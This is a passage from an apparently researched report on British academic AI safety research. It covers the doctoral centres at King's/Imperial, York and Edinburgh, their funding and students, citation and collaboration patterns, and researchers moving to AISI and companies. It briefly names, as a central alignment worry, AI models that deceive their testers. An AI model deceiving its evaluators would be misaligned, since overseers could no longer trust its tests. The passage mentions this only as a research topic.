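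STAI would look for a rule that the hospital assistant's ranking provably obeys. York would ask whether the ranking is still safe a year later, when nurses have stopped checking it. Edinburgh might ask how well the assistant understands a patient who speaks a minority language. All three centres want explanations that people can use, but none of these three statements mentions a model that deceives its testers, a central worry in alignment research.

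York does introduce its applicants to alignment. University of York's *Frequently asked questions* has a main reading list of 12 publications, including *Concrete problems in AI safety* (2016), whose authors include two of the three people who later proposed debate. Six of the 12 have York authors, and none comes from Imperial's verification or argumentation groups or from UCL's work on debate and open-endedness. The newest item dates from 2023, so the absence of Khan's debate experiment is understandable, but both Imperial groups had been publishing for years by then. A short list for applicants is only weak evidence of what York's researchers read.

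### The doctoral centres

A centre for doctoral training (CDT) admits a group of PhD students each year and teaches them together alongside their separate projects. In its 2023 competition for centres that would each admit five yearly groups, UKRI offered to pay the full economic cost instead of the usual 80%.

| Centre | Universities | First intake | Students | Last intake under its main grant |
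|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAI | King's and Imperial | 2019 | 45 in three of five intakes | Probably 2023 |
| SAINTS | York | 2024 | 60 planned | 2028 |
| Designing Responsible NLP | Edinburgh | 2024 | More than 50 planned | 2028 |

STAI began as part of a £100 million national programme, according to King's College London's *King's to share in £100 million investment in AI* (2019). It admitted 11 students in 2020, 14 in 2022 and 20 in 2023 (UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI 2020, 2022, 2023).

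King's then bid for a successor called Safe, Trusted and Responsible AI. The bid reached a shortlist of 32, but UKRI did not choose it as one of the 12 centres that shared £117 million that autumn. UKRI was still interested in the subject. Three of the six shortlisted bids whose titles referred to safe, trustworthy, responsible or dependable AI won funding, compared with nine of the other 26. If UKRI divided the money equally, York and Edinburgh received about £19.5 million between them, nearly three-quarters of the value of the Alignment Project.

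Since then, STAI has advertised "aligned" places, whose holders join its activities but get their funding elsewhere. Its *Apply Now* notice offered at least four. STAI offered one for June 2025, on how people could audit AI assistants that write articles. That student was to work on Simone Stumpf's Glasgow-led auditing project, so the place connects a safety centre in London with the Responsible AI UK consortium.

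STAI has continued to hold events. In July 2025 it ran a two-day retreat and a summer school, which brought over 60 people to Imperial from Britain and abroad, according to the UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI. This is a good sign, but the grant is still having an effect. Students who began in 2023 are on four-year programmes, so STAI will have some students of its own until about 2027. If people still come after that, it will be a stronger sign.

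York and Edinburgh are still recruiting. York planned to open the competition for its fourth group in November or December 2026, according to University of York's *PhD in Safe AI (SAINTS CDT)*. York admits about 12 students a year. Edinburgh aims for 10 to 12 and named 13 in its second group. If they filled their places in 2026, the two centres now have about 70 students between them. Their fifth and last planned groups start in 2028, and recruiting after that would need new funding. Edinburgh's programme ends in September 2033, according to Design Informatics' *Designing Responsible NLP*.

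Not all these students will be safety researchers in the sense of trying to prevent serious harm. York comes closest, with one theme on keeping systems safe as they change and another on keeping them safe as they take over more decisions. It accepts lawyers, philosophers and sociologists, and sends those who can't program to a boot camp first. At Edinburgh, one student compares the internal workings of different models, which is clearly relevant to safety. Others work on accents in artificial speech, AI in investment decisions, and generative AI and the afterlife. Counting every student at the centre as a safety researcher would exaggerate the size of the field.

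The centres have also brought separate groups together. Alessio Lomuscio and Francesca Toni, who lead Imperial's work on verification and argumentation, both helped found STAI (UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI's *People*). Patrick Henriksen, who developed the verifier VeriNet with Lomuscio, was among its first students (UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI). Gabriel Freedman, who led the research on argumentative language models, is another of its students. People who prove properties of neural networks and people who build argument graphs could therefore attend the same classes, hackathons and retreats, though they may not have used one another's results.

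In Scotland, the bid for another of the 12 centres, on dependable robotics at Heriot-Watt and Edinburgh, named Helen Hastie, Subramanian Ramamoorthy and Ekaterina Komendantskaya. Hastie and Ramamoorthy had led the Trust and Governance nodes of Trustworthy Autonomous Systems, and Komendantskaya works on verification. Their collaboration therefore gained a second source of funding before the first ran out. Edinburgh's NLP centre also has links with the university's ethicists. Ewa Luger, who co-directs BRAID, was on the NLP centre's bid team, and the Centre for Technomoral Futures lists Jacqueline Rowe, a student at the NLP centre, as one of its own students.

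### Citations, conferences and names

Citation is a more direct test of whether groups use one another's work. Suppose four British groups publish equal numbers of safety papers, and one of them cites those papers 400 times. If it cited all four groups equally, 300 of those citations would go to the other three. If only 60 do, the ratio of actual to expected citations is 60/300, or 0.2. A ratio near 1 would suggest one community, and a ratio near 0 several. Every group favours its own work, so the ratio would need to be compared with that of an established field such as robotics.

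Joint papers are easier to find but can mislead. One paper with authors at ten universities connects 45 pairs of universities, even if the authors met only once. A count should therefore include how many joint papers each pair has and over how many years.

York's work on safety cases is an example of real exchange. Joshua Clymer and colleagues drew on a review co-written at York, and York researchers later found a gap in the cyber template that AISI had helped write. Toni's group and the UCL debate researchers would be a good pair to examine next. They work a few miles apart, and both study whether arguments produced by models can lead to a correct verdict. Their reference lists would show whether either group has learned from the other.

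STAI's students mostly present to specialists. Henriksen and Benedikt Brückner had papers at AAAI, a large general AI conference, in 2023. Others from the centre have spoken at conferences on software testing and on reinforcement learning, and Freedman presented at a workshop on argument mining. Students need such papers to get academic jobs, so this doesn't count against a safety community. But if students met only at these events, one who tests software would rarely meet one who studies argument.

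STAI also runs its own conference, according to UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI's *PhD programme*, and the 2025 symposium in Northumbria drew a large crowd from across AI. The Turing was once an obvious meeting place, but its new focus on defence may exclude some researchers. If attendance lists showed the same people from York, London and Edinburgh at safety events year after year, that would be much better evidence of a community than one large crowd.

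The names people choose suggest where they draw boundaries. In December 2023, the University of York's *Applications now open for PhD in Safe AI* (2023) called SAINTS the UK's "first and only" multidisciplinary PhD programme focused solely on AI safety. STAI, a well-known centre in London, had welcomed its fifth group two months earlier. York's claim is odd, even though recruiters often claim firsts and York could reply that STAI also covers trust and favours one family of techniques.

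SAINTS combines responsible AI with safety. In the University of York's *Meet Dr Jennifer Chubb*, the sociologist who leads SAINTS's responsible AI training says she helps ensure that students' safety research serves the public interest. Edinburgh's centre is more often described in terms other than AI safety. Mapping the Arts and Humanities' *UKRI AI Centre for Doctoral Training in Designing Responsible Natural Language Processing*, a national directory entry, tags it with responsible AI, explainable AI and AI ethics, but not AI safety.

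Student societies would be a cleaner test of identity, because joining one brings neither a grant nor a degree. A survey of AI safety groups at UCL, Imperial, Edinburgh, King's and Bristol could ask how many members go on to do research in the field and whether they know anyone in the other groups. Some of this contact already happens outside London's universities. In 2025 Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *AI Safety Fast Track* invited students and professionals from the London area to a course in Cambridge that included dinners and socials with safety researchers.

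### Where people go

The table lists seven moves by people whose work bears on safety.

| Person | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Elena Botoeva | Imperial | University of Kent |
| Richard Willis | STAI | Postdoctoral post on Yali Du's project at King's |
| Robert Kirk | UCL | AISI |
| Alexandra Souly | UCL | AISI |
| Akbir Khan | UCL | Anthropic |
| Atoosa Kasirzadeh | Edinburgh | Carnegie Mellon |
| Stefano Albrecht | Edinburgh | Nanyang Technological University |

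Two of the seven stayed at British universities, two joined a government institute, one joined a company and two went to universities abroad. These proportions are weak evidence about researchers in general, because a move to Anthropic is easy to notice, while Toni, who stayed at Imperial, isn't in the table. Willis's move is also hard to classify, because AISI pays for the project but he remains an academic.

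Some researchers hold joint posts with companies. Rocktäschel, who took his PhD at UCL and then worked at Oxford and Meta, held his UCL chair while leading a team at Google DeepMind. Noah Siegel also combined UCL with DeepMind, and Kasirzadeh held a research post with DeepMind before joining Edinburgh's Centre for Technomoral Futures. People evidently move in both directions, so a departure need not be permanent. A list of university staff would not show how much a company influences a group's research. The share of the group's papers with company co-authors would be a better guide.

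Short external programmes let students try other work without leaving their universities. Aryo Gema did part of his research on long reasoning in Anthropic's fellowship programme while at Edinburgh. Israel Mason-Williams, an aligned student at STAI, won a place in 2025 on the Talos Fellowship, a policy programme (UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI).

The AI Security Institute has recruited over 100 technical staff and says senior members previously worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Kirk and Souly are at most 2% of these staff. Many more may have come from universities outside Oxford and Cambridge, but checking this would require a list of staff and their previous posts.

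York and Edinburgh can't provide much evidence on this question yet, since their first students are due to finish in 2028. SAINTS has more than 30 partners outside the university, and some of them expect to offer its graduates jobs. Through a government pilot called TechExpert, Edinburgh offered its British students £31,000 a year for 2026, about £10,000 more than overseas students on the same course. The extra money makes a PhD easier to afford but doesn't create permanent university posts. STAI's earliest groups should have finished, so it is the place to look first. A list of their jobs one year and five years after graduation would be more useful than individual stories.

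### Three readings

Most of the known ties between British academics in this field run within one city or one funder's programme, and only a few reach from London to York or Edinburgh. Three examples support the most hopeful reading, which is that these academics already form one community but use different words for it. STAI taught verification and argumentation students together, the Scottish robotics centre united people who study trust, governance and proof, and a student in London joined an auditing project led from Glasgow.

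The second reading is that several communities exist but rarely meet. One works on proof, logic and argument at King's and Imperial. Another builds safety cases at York, a third studies responsible AI from Edinburgh, Glasgow and Southampton, and a fourth, around UCL, works closely with AISI and the companies. The three centres' definitions, York's reading list and the scarcity of joint Systemic grants all support this reading. It fits the available evidence best, but "rarely" is still a guess without citation counts and attendance lists. The communities also overlap. Ibrahim Habli, for example, leads SAINTS and has also led a project on responsibility.

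On the third reading, universities mainly supply people and ideas to AISI and the companies. UCL is the best example, since Khan, Kirk and Souly all left for Anthropic or AISI, and Rocktäschel and Siegel held posts at DeepMind. York supplied ideas through decades of work on safety cases, which AISI and OpenAI later took up. But York also trains people for hospitals, regulators and industry, and a university can supply others while sustaining its own community, just as medical schools train doctors for hospitals and still have plenty of research communities.

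A change in funding would help distinguish the three. Suppose AISI's next grant programme asked only for research on models that deceive their testers. If the universities form one community, researchers would form new teams across them, perhaps with York writing the safety argument and Imperial checking the parts that can be proved. If they form separate communities, most researchers outside UCL would leave the bidding to UCL and apply to UKRI instead. If universities are mainly suppliers, the people best qualified to apply would already be working for AISI or a company. It would then matter whether they still wrote papers with their old colleagues, because a researcher who moves to AISI but keeps publishing with UCL is still part of a community there.
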